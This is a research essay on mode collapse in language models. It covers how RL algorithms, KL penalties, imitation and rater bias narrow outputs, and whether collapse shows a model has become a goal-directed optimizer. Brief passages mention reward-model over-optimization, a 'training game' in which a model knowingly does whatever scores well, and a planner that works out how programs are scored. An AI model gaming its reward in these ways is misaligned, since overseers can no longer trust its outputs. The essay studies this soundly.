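GX-Chen and colleagues also change the reward, but they use the reference model's probabilities, while IPS-GRPO uses the policy's current ones. Before testing their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), they checked whether small policies reach the optimum the formula predicts.

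In one of these checks, a policy could choose between two groups of good outputs. One group had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula for the tilted distribution implies that the best policy switches its preference at β = (1.0 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05), or about 0.13. In training, the policy preferred the lower-reward outputs at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward ones at β = 0.10. When the rewards were equal, the trained policy never came to prefer the output that the reference model gave less often. In these small cases, the objective predicts which output the policy will favor as well as the loss of variety.

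MARA can even out the good outputs with a tiny correction to the rewards. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer a hundred times as often as another, both have a reward of 1, and β = 0.001. Raising the rarer answer's reward to about 1.005 makes the optimal policy give both answers equally often instead of keeping the 100-to-1 ratio. This remedy depends on having a KL penalty. If β is zero, the correction is also zero, and the good outputs have equal rewards.

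The change takes two lines of pseudocode and leaves the rest of the training algorithm unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues report that it made language models' outputs more varied with no loss of quality, on tasks with and without checkable answers, and did the same for a model that designs molecules. It worked with both the reverse and forward KL penalties, but neither penalty was enough without it. This result supports their claim that the direction of the divergence matters less than the rewards and the strength of the penalty.

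MARA and IPS-GRPO both restore variety by giving more reward to rarer good answers, without separately scoring how different the answers are. Neither experiment tested for a representation of a goal inside the model, and the return of variety is not evidence for or against one. A unified optimizer that pursued reward would vary its answers once varied answers earned more reward, and so would a model that simulates a single character, because training would make that character's rarer answers more probable.

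### The same reward under different algorithms

Petrenko and colleagues kept the reward fixed and varied the training algorithm. They trained two open models from Alibaba, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday tasks in simulated apps. At the end of each attempt, automatic tests set the reward by checking whether the apps were in the right state. They also trained the smaller model on 563 competition mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching the reference answer. They tried to keep the algorithms otherwise as similar as possible.

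| Algorithm | Use of each batch | Limit on changes in probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | One pass | None | Falls considerably less than under GRPO |
| GRPO | Two passes, several updates | 20% up or down, per token | Falls by nearly 90% |
| DAPO | Two passes, several updates | 28% up, 20% down, per token | Falls much less, and sometimes rises |
| GSPO | Two passes, several updates | Applies to the whole reply, with more room upwards | Falls much less |

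All four algorithms are meant to raise the same expected reward, so the objective doesn't explain why GRPO lost so much more entropy than the others. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is the cleanest comparison because it takes one step along an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward, then draws a new batch. DAPO and GSPO discard parts of the gradient asymmetrically, so they follow the stated objective less exactly. In some runs with the 32-billion-parameter model, DAPO's entropy rose uncontrollably.

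Numerical precision can also affect whether entropy collapses. When Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on AppWorld with DAPO, entropy collapsed under the usual 16-bit format. It rose when they switched to a more precise 16-bit format and stopped rounding the model's outputs, while keeping the objective, model, task and algorithm the same. They suggest that some collapses in earlier papers may have been artefacts of this kind.

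Another experiment gives reason to doubt that fresh samples are enough to prevent collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with either eight updates per batch or one. Entropy followed almost the same curve in both versions, starting at about 0.25, falling sharply in the first 50 steps and soon coming close to zero.

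This result may differ from the RLOO result because of the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math was trained specially on mathematics and may already have preferred the answers that earn reward. Xu and colleagues also used a learning rate 2.83 times as high when training with one update per batch, which could have offset the smaller number of updates.

Xu and colleagues then estimated, for each token, whether an update would raise or lower entropy. During the first 50 steps, the decreases far outweighed the increases. Their method weights the two kinds of update differently so that they cancel. For example, if the decreases total 3 units and the increases total 1, it halves the decreases and multiplies the increases by 1.5, so both total 1.5. Entropy was more stable with this method than with the alternatives they tried, and the models trained with it did best overall on six mathematics benchmarks.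 The reward is unchanged, but the weighted updates no longer average to the gradient of expected reward. Like Turner and Einhorn's ACTDE, the method keeps variety by departing from that gradient.

Petrenko and colleagues also tested controlling entropy directly. One of their methods, REPO-R, adjusts the advantages to favour rare correct tokens and penalize rare wrong ones less. A controller doubles the strength of this adjustment when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above. This kept entropy steady and scored higher than GRPO. A model trained with GRPO on mathematics did poorly when later trained on AppWorld, and so did one trained on AppWorld first and mathematics second. Models that had kept their entropy continued to learn on the new task. A collapsed policy rarely samples anything new, so further training has little to reinforce.

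### From token entropy to variety of answers

Most of these experiments measured entropy per token, which doesn't show directly whether a model has lost any answers. Kakkar and colleagues also measured Pass@16, the share of questions that the model gets right at least once in 16 attempts. For the 31-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy, one attempt | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond instruction tuning | 71.2% | 76.9% |
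| Imitation of worked solutions | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 74.3% | 81.9% |

Reinforcement learning made single attempts more accurate but hardly changed the set of questions the model could answer at all. That set didn't shrink even though the model's entropy fell to a fraction of its starting value, so the loss of entropy seems to have done little harm here. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), however, reports that training on correctness frequently lowers Pass@*k* while raising single-attempt accuracy, and that the model often loses skills it had before.

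Pass@16 also doesn't measure variety, since it counts a question as solved whether the model writes one correct query or ten. In 16 attempts at a question, the trained 31-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 3.4 different queries, and the trained E4B model wrote 6.3. These counts are ambiguous, because differently worded queries can return the same rows.

A policy can keep variety at one level and lose it at another. In Sinha and colleagues' grid with 35 paths to one endpoint and 7 to another, the policy trained with IPS-GRPO kept reaching both endpoints about equally often but settled on a few paths to each. This happened because IPS-GRPO increases the reward for rarely reached endpoints but not for rarely used paths.

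Training can also change the model's predictions on text for which it receives no reward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that entropy fell on the tokens of the prompts as well as the replies, and that it fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. Since the reward scores only replies, the effect on prompts presumably came through the network's shared weights. The paper also reports that models that collapsed more severely were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. This weakens one of Korbak and colleagues' reasons for keeping the whole distribution, because the probabilities that remain after a collapse may no longer be good estimates of uncertainty.

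## Collapse in released models, including models trained without reinforcement learning

Researchers running a controlled experiment know what differed between two training runs, but outsiders studying a company's released model usually see only its outputs and have to guess why they have collapsed. The report that made "mode collapse" a common term for language models attributed the collapse to the wrong cause.

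### The case of text-davinci-002

In November 2022, janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with no training beyond pretraining, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When janus asked whether bugs are real, davinci's replies varied widely, while text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer and often gave its next token a probability above 99 percent.

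The two models also differed when janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The most likely number for text-davinci-002 was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10 and 70 percent depending on the prompt. But when the prompt imitated a Python session about to print a random number, text-davinci-002 gave a flatter distribution than davinci did.

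janus also found collapse when asking the model for anonymous message-board stories about a lawyer whom LaMDA, a Google chatbot, had supposedly hired. The narrator kept leaving just as the story was getting started. Few training examples could have looked like this, so janus doubted that the model had memorized a cautious stock answer.

In another test, janus changed the middle of a reply about bugs and let the model carry on. The model usually continued sensibly from the change and then returned to its original ending, once word for word. janus called such endings attractors and found none in davinci.

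Some people suggested to janus that text-davinci-002 was just davinci at a lower temperature. Temperature is a sampling setting, *T*, that raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results, so a higher temperature gives a flatter distribution. Raising text-davinci-002's temperature to 1.4 hardly changed its replies. At 1.9 they followed the same template but soon turned into nonsense. This can happen if, for example, one token has a probability of about 99 percent, a sensible alternative has about 1 percent, and 50,000 nonsense tokens have one in a billion each. At a temperature of 1.9, the nonsense tokens' combined probability rises to about 46 percent, while the sensible alternative's rises to only about 4 percent.

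| | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.4 | *T* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured token | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| Sensible alternative | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| All nonsense tokens together | 0.005% | 2% | 46% |

As the temperature rises, the sensible alternative gains very little probability before nonsense takes over. A lower temperature could still be part of the explanation, and one reader replied that fine-tuning might mostly scale up all the logits, which has the same effect. But scaling up the logits can't change how the answers rank, and text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers had little relation to davinci's. OpenAI probably didn't build text-davinci-002 from davinci. janus thought code-davinci-002 was a more likely starting point, and its number preferences were close to davinci's.

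### The correction

janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the original title of the report ended with "due to RLHF". Later that month, several sources told janus that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 in this way. janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had questioned the assumption. It was an easy mistake to make. OpenAI's paper on its instruction-following models described reinforcement learning, while a side note in a blog post said that the versions available to customers used "a similar but slightly different training method".

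Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes that method as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. Humans wrote some of the examples as demonstrations, and others were model outputs that had received high scores. The next model, text-davinci-003, was the one OpenAI trained with PPO against a reward model.

Training a model to imitate highly scored outputs still favors outputs that score well. Suppose a model produces two replies equally often, and human raters give one the top score 60 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. If developers keep only the top-scored samples and train the model to imitate them, the better reply becomes twice as likely as the other. This is a single Bayesian update of the kind Korbak and colleagues describe, with the chance of a top score as the likelihood. If the developers repeated the process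 with samples from each new model, the ratio would double each time, and after seven rounds the better reply would appear about 99 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning could also have contributed through the training data. An OpenAI researcher later said that the highly scored samples came from a mix of earlier models, but didn't say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some of them had collapsed under reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could have copied their narrow outputs. So a model can collapse without any reinforcement learning of its own, but this case doesn't show that text-davinci-002 would have collapsed if none of its training data had come from models trained with reinforcement learning.

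### Stories that end in a wedding

Reinforcement learning can also produce extreme collapse. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus about a GPT model that the company had accidentally over-optimized for a positive sentiment reward. Its stories ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break mid-story and began an unrelated story about a wedding. This account is second-hand, with no published data, and Christiano said that OpenAI had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset.

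The same ending appeared across prompts because the reward for positive sentiment scored every story on the same feature, and weddings may have scored highest. A reward for answering the user's question would favour different replies to different questions. This fits the contrast janus noticed, since text-davinci-002 had separate attractors for different kinds of prompt.

A better documented case, which janus also discusses, comes from OpenAI's work on summarization. OpenAI trained a reward model on human ratings, then trained a summarization model too hard against it. The resulting summaries followed a fixed template that included misspellings such as "postponees", which probably no rater wanted.

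### Comparing the GPT-3 family

In March 2023, a follow-up to janus's report directly compared the pretrained model code-davinci-002 with the supervised text-davinci-002 and with text-davinci-003, which was trained by reinforcement learning. It measured the entropy of the next token on two of janus's random-number prompts and two new ones, which imitated a Python session and a command line. OpenAI's interface didn't give probabilities for every token, so the follow-up also calculated an upper bound on the entropy by spreading the remaining probability evenly over all tokens other than the numbers from 0 to 100.

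On janus's first prompt, text-davinci-003 didn't collapse onto 97. Across the four main prompts, none of the three models was consistently the most or least varied, and on a further prompt the pretrained model had the lowest entropy. The follow-up found no strong reason to expect more collapse from reinforcement learning than from supervised fine-tuning, and suggested that the KL penalty might even protect against collapse.

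The follow-up also tried the story about LaMDA's lawyer on davinci. Somebody left in six of ten continuations, three got stuck repeating themselves, and one did neither. The ending may therefore have been a natural way to continue that prompt rather than something fine-tuning introduced. But the follow-up used a temperature of 0.3, which makes likely continuations more common, so six in ten probably overstates how often davinci would end the story this way at its normal temperature.

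Readers objected to the conclusion on several grounds:

- The first version compared the tuned models with davinci, which wasn't their starting point. The follow-up's main comparison switched to code-davinci-002 after readers pointed this out.
- One reader had spent hours generating Japanese verse and found the opposite of what the follow-up reported. Text-davinci-002 varied its topics and forms without trouble, while every poem from text-davinci-003 had the tone of a greeting card.
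- The entropy of the next token can miss the kind of collapse that people notice. A model whose stories all end in weddings might choose its words quite freely on the way there.

The last objection is the most serious, because next-token entropy works for random numbers but can't show whether reinforcement learning narrows the content of poems or stories. A measure based on meaning was tried for the follow-up but dropped because it rated similar replies as very different. A note added after OpenAI released GPT-4 acknowledges that reinforcement learning made that model's probabilities less accurate and more concentrated. Four prompts are enough to show that reinforcement learning doesn't always cause more collapse than supervised fine-tuning, but too few to show that the two have equal effects in general.

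*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) looked at the content of stories instead. Three OpenAI models each wrote 1,458 stories. The prompts varied the supposed author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, as well as the audience and the type of story. Software grouped the stories by shared vocabulary. Most stories from davinci-instruct-beta, whose only fine-tuning was supervised, fell into no clear group. The same was true of text-davinci-003, even though it was trained with reinforcement learning. Only gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, was markedly repetitive. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary kept appearing in its stories regardless of the supposed author.

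If reinforcement learning alone caused this repetition, text-davinci-003 should have shown it too. Hamilton suspects "overalignment", meaning too much reinforcement learning, but gpt-3.5-turbo was also fine-tuned further for conversation, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. It also didn't include a model that had only been pretrained for comparison.

Developers rarely publish enough about their training to resolve such questions, and they may withdraw a model before anyone else can repeat a test. Hamilton expected OpenAI to retire several of the models in the study within a year. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces another recurring story, about a lighthouse keeper always named Elias, to training documents. By its own account, it is the first study to do this for a specific case of collapse.

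### A preference for familiar text

Human ratings may themselves push a model towards its most common outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters prefer text that feels familiar, even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this typicality bias and measure familiarity by the probability that a pretrained model gives the text. The reward that training maximizes then has an extra term,

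*r*(*y*) = *r*ₜᵣᵤₑ(*y*) + α log π₀(*y*),

where *r*ₜᵣᵤₑ is the real quality of the output, π₀ is the reference model and α is the strength of the bias. If we put this reward into the formula for the tilted distribution, the extra term becomes a power of π₀, and the best policy under a KL penalty is

*q*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^γ exp(*r*ₜᵣᵤₑ(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Without the bias, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the probability ratio of two equally good outputs the same as in the reference model. The bias raises that ratio to the power γ. If the reference model is three times as likely to answer 13 as 17, and the two answers are equally good, the ratio grows to 9 when α equals β and to 729 when α is five times β.

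To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both replies answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more predictable reply more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 ± 0.07 using one pretrained model to measure predictability and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

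These estimates support a positive α, but we can't use them to calculate γ for a real training run. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output, and HelpSteer's rating scale may differ from the reward model's. Equally correct replies may also differ in clarity, so some of the apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for better writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that improbable text is often defective, including a finding that higher temperatures increase incoherence more than novelty.

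Typicality bias also doesn't explain the random numbers. All the numbers are equally good answers, so the formula predicts that a tuned model will settle on the number the reference model gives most often. But in janus's tests, text-davinci-002 often settled on 97, while the pretrained models leaned towards 42, and Ansari found a similar mismatch in newer models. The bias is a more plausible cause of collapse in jokes and stories, where some answers can feel more familiar to raters than others. Zhang and colleagues think it adds to the effects of the training algorithm.

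Their remedy, verbalized sampling, leaves the model unchanged and asks it for several replies at once, each with a probability. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those produced by asking for one reply at a time, and it recovered 66.8 percent of the pretrained model's diversity. A different prompt can therefore bring back much of the variety that seems to have disappeared. The improvement may not come from the probabilities, though, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all possible answers worked about as well or better. On simple questions with many answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the answers in up to 100 attempts when asked for a full list, compared with 77.6 percent using the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

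### Imitation as a cause of collapse

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to maximize, but its objective can also have a near-deterministic optimum. For each prompt *x* with an example reply *y*, training minimizes −log π(*y* | *x*), which reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives that reply a probability of 1. If the data contain only one reply per prompt, the best policy on those prompts is deterministic. If they contain several, the best policy reproduces their proportions, so a model trained on a 70/30 split between two replies should also produce them 70/30. A model that maximizes reward would instead give the better reply a probability of 1. Narrow data or memorization can therefore cause collapse under imitation, but one reply being better than another can't cause it alone.

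Karouzos, Tan and Aletras could measure the effect of each training stage separately because the developers of Olmo 3 released a copy of the model after each one. They ran 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, sampled 16 replies per prompt, and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The "Think" models reason at length before answering, and the "Instruct" models answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and then reinforcement learning. The "RL-Zero" models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

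| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models had lost most of their variety before they received any reward. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data, about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models. Imitation can also restore some variety. The Instruct models began from the fine-tuned Think model, which had 38 percent of the original variety. Further fine-tuning on replies from a wider range of sources raised this to 62 percent.

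The small effect of reinforcement learning in these averages should be read cautiously. The RL-Zero models answered 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 56 percent for the pretrained model. Training had evidently not changed them much on that task, so the result is weak evidence about what strong reward maximization would do. On the same problems, the Instruct model lost 37 percent of the original diversity during its reinforcement-learning stage. The type of reward also mattered. RL-Zero kept 99 percent of its diversity when rewarded for following formatting instructions and 88 percent when rewarded for working code.

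Some of the lost diversity was among incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10 percent of the loss remained on one coding benchmark, compared with 57 to 64 percent on mathematics and 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions.

They conclude that changes at the time of use can't undo collapse, because variety didn't return when they made the Think models answer without reasoning first. But they tried no other change of this kind, and verbalized sampling, which changes the prompt, recovered a good deal of variety in other models.

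DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models that wrote the Think data, was trained with reinforcement learning, so the models trained on that data may have inherited some of their narrowness from a reward, as text-davinci-002 may have. DPO is also related to reward maximization, because its objective is derived from the same KL-penalized optimum. The experiment therefore shows that a model can lose most of its variety by imitating text, before it is rewarded for any of its own outputs, but not how much collapse would remain if nobody had maximized a reward at any point.

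Collapse is therefore a poor sign that an optimizer has formed. If reward maximization is what builds a unified optimizer, a model trained only to imitate others hasn't been through that process, yet its outputs can be just as narrow. Near-deterministic replies from a released model don't even show that its developers used reinforcement learning.

Reward maximization is enough to produce collapse when training maximizes reward well and one output scores best, but it can't explain a loss of variety that came before any training on reward. Narrow data, raters' preferences and reward maximization could each have contributed to collapse in a released model whose training history is unpublished, and the model's outputs alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

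## What collapse can and cannot show about a unified optimizer

On prompts that triggered collapse, text-davinci-002's outputs lost variety, and the model seemed to janus to behave more like a coherent agent with a goal than like a simulator of possible texts. janus didn't claim to know what this meant. Several other writers have also treated collapse as tentative evidence of agency, but none asserts outright that a collapsed model must contain a unified optimizer.

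### The inference in its strongest form

Charlie Steiner's *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as "sorta training the AI to be an agent" that moves through text instead of the physical world. The model learns to prefer some continuations and picks words that steer towards them. Steiner contrasts this with conditioning, in which developers put a human rating before each text, train a model to predict the next token, and then prompt it with a high rating. A conditioned model is still trained to reproduce the whole range of highly rated texts, whereas Steiner says RLHF favours removing any variation that could materially affect the score.

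*Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists mode collapse as something to expect from reinforcement learning. In a separate item, it treats OpenAI's wedding-party model as "weak evidence" for playing the training game, a scenario in which a model knowingly does whatever scores well.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* asks whether RLHF leaves a model as a predictor conditioned on text that scores well or turns it into an agent that optimizes for reward. It calls the first possibility the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" and considers it plausible but uncertain. It treats collapse as a hint that RLHF models may differ from pretrained ones in other, more worrying ways, but it does not claim that agency is one of them.

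*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed argument. It argues that an agent carrying out a long task must be able to predict its own later actions, so concentrated probability is "not just a spurious byproduct of RLHF". If each token of a 500-token reply has a 1 percent chance of derailing it, fewer than 1 percent of replies will reach the end intact. A model that only predicts text must keep some probability on such tokens if real documents contain them, but an agent that needs the reply to work must avoid them.

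The strongest argument for inferring agency from collapse is that predictors have to preserve variety while agents have to restrict it, so a model that has gone from varied to nearly deterministic has probably become more of an agent.

### How far collapse should move an estimate

Li and colleagues' argument is a reason to expect collapse from an optimizer. To use collapse as evidence for an optimizer, we also need to know how often models collapse without one. Bayes' rule combines the two:

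odds after seeing collapse = odds before × P(collapse | optimizer) / P(collapse | persona).

Suppose that, knowing only that a model has had a lot of reinforcement learning, we put the probability of a unified optimizer at 20 percent and the probability of a peaked persona distribution at 80 percent. Suppose also that collapse has a probability of 95 percent under the first hypothesis and 90 percent under the second. These figures are only illustrations. After we observe collapse, the probability of an optimizer is

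0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91,

or about 21 percent.

A better argument that agents must collapse would hardly change this result. Even if an optimizer were certain to collapse, the probability of an optimizer given collapse would be 21.7 percent. The result depends much more on the probability of collapse under the persona hypothesis, which would have to be below 24 percent for collapse to make an optimizer more likely than not. That seems much too low for a model that developers have trained hard on a reward with one best output and a weak KL penalty, because the optimum is then near-deterministic whatever is inside the model.

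Finding that such a model had *not* collapsed would be more informative. With the same figures, the probability of an optimizer would fall from 20 to 11 percent, because a varied policy is twice as likely under the persona hypothesis (10 percent) as under the optimizer hypothesis (5 percent).

Testing more prompts doesn't help much either, because the results aren't independent. Once we know that a strong reward has narrowed a model's replies to one prompt, we should expect narrow replies to similar prompts under either hypothesis. Ten collapsed prompts would raise the estimate to less than the 30 percent we would get if each were independent evidence.

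Collapse is slightly stronger evidence of an optimizer when we don't know how developers trained the model. Suppose that half of all models have had heavy reinforcement learning, and that an optimizer forms in 20 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. Suppose also that all the heavily trained models collapse, and that 60 percent of the rest do too, because models can also collapse through imitation. The probability that a model contains an optimizer is then 11 percent before we see collapse and 13 percent after. The increase comes mostly from collapse making it more likely that the model had heavy reinforcement learning. If we knew that it had, the estimate would rise to 20 percent.

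*Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses a finding that has the same limitation as collapse when used as evidence. In one set of experiments, larger models did better after RLHF mainly because they started from a better position. The conditioning hypothesis predicts this, but the paper adds that other hypotheses plausibly do too, in which case the finding doesn't distinguish between them.

### Determinism without agency, and agency without determinism

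A lookup table with one stored reply per prompt is completely deterministic, even if its replies are bad, and it has no goals. We can also make any pretrained language model deterministic by setting the temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most likely next token. This doesn't change the network's weights, so it can't create an optimizer there.

Every deterministic policy, including the lookup table, maximizes some reward, such as one that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. So we also can't infer a unified optimizer from the fact that a collapsed policy acts as if it were maximizing something.

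Conversely, an optimizer may have good reason to be unpredictable. One that plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can study its habits should choose its moves at random. An optimizer may also vary its choices when several are equally good. A planner that earns a point for any prime number between 10 and 20 might pick a different one each time.

Li and colleagues' argument allows for both cases. A planner needs to predict only the behaviour that its plan depends on, which may be a small part of what it writes.

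### Three systems with one policy

Suppose a company trains a coding model on 10,000 programming tasks. The reward is 1 for a program that passes a set of tests, minus a small amount for length, and each task has exactly one best program. Three systems could all reach the optimum:

- a table that stores the best program for each task;
- a fixed persona, a careful programmer who wants the user's code to work and dislikes wasted lines;
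- a planner that works out how the company scores programs and writes whatever will score highest.

On the training tasks, all three produce the same 10,000 programs with probability 1. They earn the same reward, have zero entropy and are equally far from the reference model. No measurement of their outputs on these tasks can distinguish them, however many samples we take.

The reward can't distinguish them either. *The behavioral selection model*, an analysis from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever internal circuits lead to rewarded actions. If grabbing nearby trash earns a reward, training would strengthen both a simple trash-grabbing pattern and one that favours grabbing trash because it expects a reward. Redwood Research calls a pattern a "motivation" if it favours actions it expects to lead to some result, but the result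 can be as small as a closing bracket after an opening one. A network could have thousands of such motivations and no overall goal, so there are many possibilities between the table and the planner.

The persona hypothesis has a similar ambiguity. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that training for helpfulness might produce a model that predicts a very helpful AI, an AI pretending to be helpful, or simply helpful text with no particular author. All three could score equally well, so even if we knew a collapsed model was simulating a character, its replies to the training prompts wouldn't necessarily show which one.

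### Collapse on unfamiliar prompts

One objection is that a lookup table has no entry for a new prompt, yet collapse often extends to new prompts, as it did in the stories about LaMDA's lawyer. janus took this generalization as a sign that training had changed the model's algorithm. Perhaps only an agent would repeat its choice on unfamiliar prompts.

This is a good argument against a pure lookup table, but personas generalize too. A character who avoids controversy will avoid it in a strange story as well as when answering an ordinary question. One reader of janus's report described the model as a simulator that had become more certain about which world it was in, and so returned to it after an interruption. When the reader inserted "you are a murderer" into a wedding toast, the text went back to being wholesome.

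Simpler changes also generalize. If fine-tuning mostly scaled up the logits, the model would become more confident on every prompt, including those unlike any in training.

Li and colleagues also found that collapse applied mainly to the kind of text that the models themselves produce. When RLHF models continued text they had generated, they gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the pretrained models. On text written by people, however, the RLHF models spread non-negligible probability over slightly more tokens than the pretrained models did. We would expect this pattern if training had sharpened the outputs that it sampled and rewarded. It isn't evidence against an optimizer, though, because an optimizer could also predict its own next word more confidently than someone else's.

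To separate the hypotheses, we would need to know whether the model repeats its choice on prompts that merely resemble the training prompts or on prompts where that choice would serve the same goal. We can tell these apart only with prompts where the habitual reply no longer serves the goal.

### Collapse beyond what the objective predicts

Another objection is that the objective causes some collapse, but real models collapse more than it predicts, so something else must also be responsible. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes a version of this argument. It notes that models often get stuck on one high-scoring policy and ignore others that may be equally good, which shouldn't happen if training reached the tilted distribution.

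Whether there is any excess collapse depends on beta and the rewards, because the tilted distribution can itself be near-deterministic. Sinha and colleagues start from a similar observation, that collapse persists even when developers tune training carefully, but draw the opposite conclusion, that the objective causes it.

Any real excess has several possible causes that don't involve an optimizer. The ordinary gradient favours the more likely of two equally good outputs. Small samples can eliminate an answer by chance, rounding error can hold back unlikely tokens, and raters may prefer familiar text.

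*Conditioning Predictive Models* adds an explanation based on the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining penalizes a model for missing things that people write, while training on human approval penalizes it for writing things that people wouldn't approve of. GX-Chen and colleagues' point about flexible policies also counts against this explanation, but the explanation doesn't require an agent to have formed.

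An excess would still be evidence for an optimizer if an optimizer were more likely to produce it. A goal of earning reward gives no reason to prefer one of two equally rewarded outputs, but Li and colleagues' argument suggests that a planner may settle on one outline just to make the rest of its reply predictable.

Li and colleagues looked for shared outlines by sampling 100 replies to each of 80 prompts from Llama 2 models with and without RLHF. They adjusted the sampling so that both versions had similar variety in short word sequences. With RLHF, the most common ten-word sequence still appeared in 60 percent of the replies to a prompt on average. The shared passages, which they call anchor spans, came in the same order with varied text between them. They call this common skeleton an implicit blueprint, and found one, for example, in replies about the differences between Python and JavaScript.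 The pretrained model, without RLHF, showed no such structure.

To test whether the models planned ahead, they then trained a linear probe, a simple model that reads a network's internal activations, to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. The probe was more accurate on the RLHF model's own text than on the pretrained model's own text.

Li and colleagues explain this by the RLHF model's text being more predictable, which makes it easier to predict by any method. They also found that the pretrained model's activations predicted the RLHF model's text better than the reverse. The pretrained model hadn't planned that text, so much of the probe's success must come from the text being predictable. The RLHF model could also represent its plans more clearly.

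The blueprints could also arise without planning. An outcome reward favors replies that stay coherent to the end, so training will remove tokens that make them incoherent. Li and colleagues also suggest that models return to passages that scored well before because this is less risky than exploring, and habit would be enough to explain that. They claim only "some evidence" of planning, and they studied a small number of models without repeating the training runs.

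Even clear proof of planning within a reply wouldn't show that a unified optimizer has formed, because a simulated novelist or programmer may also plan what to write. A unified optimizer would have to pursue the same goal in coding, conversation and everything else.

### What the favoured output reveals

The output a model settles on might seem more informative than the fact that it settled. If a model always produces the highest-scoring output, perhaps it represents which output scores best and has the goal of producing it.

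Training makes high-scoring outputs more common whether or not the model represents the score. The over-optimized summarizer that wrote "postponees" had found text that its reward model scored highly but people disliked. That search may have happened entirely during training, as updates made high-scoring samples more probable. The misspelling is therefore good evidence about the reward model, but poor evidence about what goal, if any, the summarizer had.

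Sometimes the output that training favours mainly reflects what the model already favoured beforehand. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) considers a reward that needs no answer key. The model answers a question several times, and each reply earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that training then drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

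Suppose a model gives answer A 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent of the time, and B is correct. In a group of five samples, A wins the vote about 68 percent of the time, so training usually reinforces A. As A becomes more likely, it wins more often, until the model gives this wrong answer almost every time. B could still take over through early luck, since it wins 32 percent of the first votes, so the result is reliable only with larger groups. Training has only amplified the model's initial tendency to answer A, but someone who saw only the trained model might conclude that it was determined to say A.

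The favoured output can therefore result from the reward, the starting probabilities or chance, and we would have to rule these out before attributing it to a goal inside the model. They are easiest to rule out when the output earns no more reward than the alternatives and was rare in the reference model. But text-davinci-002 often gave 97 when asked for a random number, which also fits this description, and it's hard to think of a goal that choosing 97 would serve.

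### One attractor for many prompts

Perhaps the most persuasive kind of collapse is a single ending that a model reaches from many starting points, because people often recognize goals by a fixed end and flexible means. OpenAI's wedding-party model is the clearest example. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* says that the model steered its text in rewarding directions "by any means necessary".

A reward that scored every story for positive sentiment can explain why the stories all ended the same way. If a unified optimizer's goal were to answer each user's question, its outputs would have no common ending, so whether outputs converge depends more on the reward than on whether a single system is choosing them.

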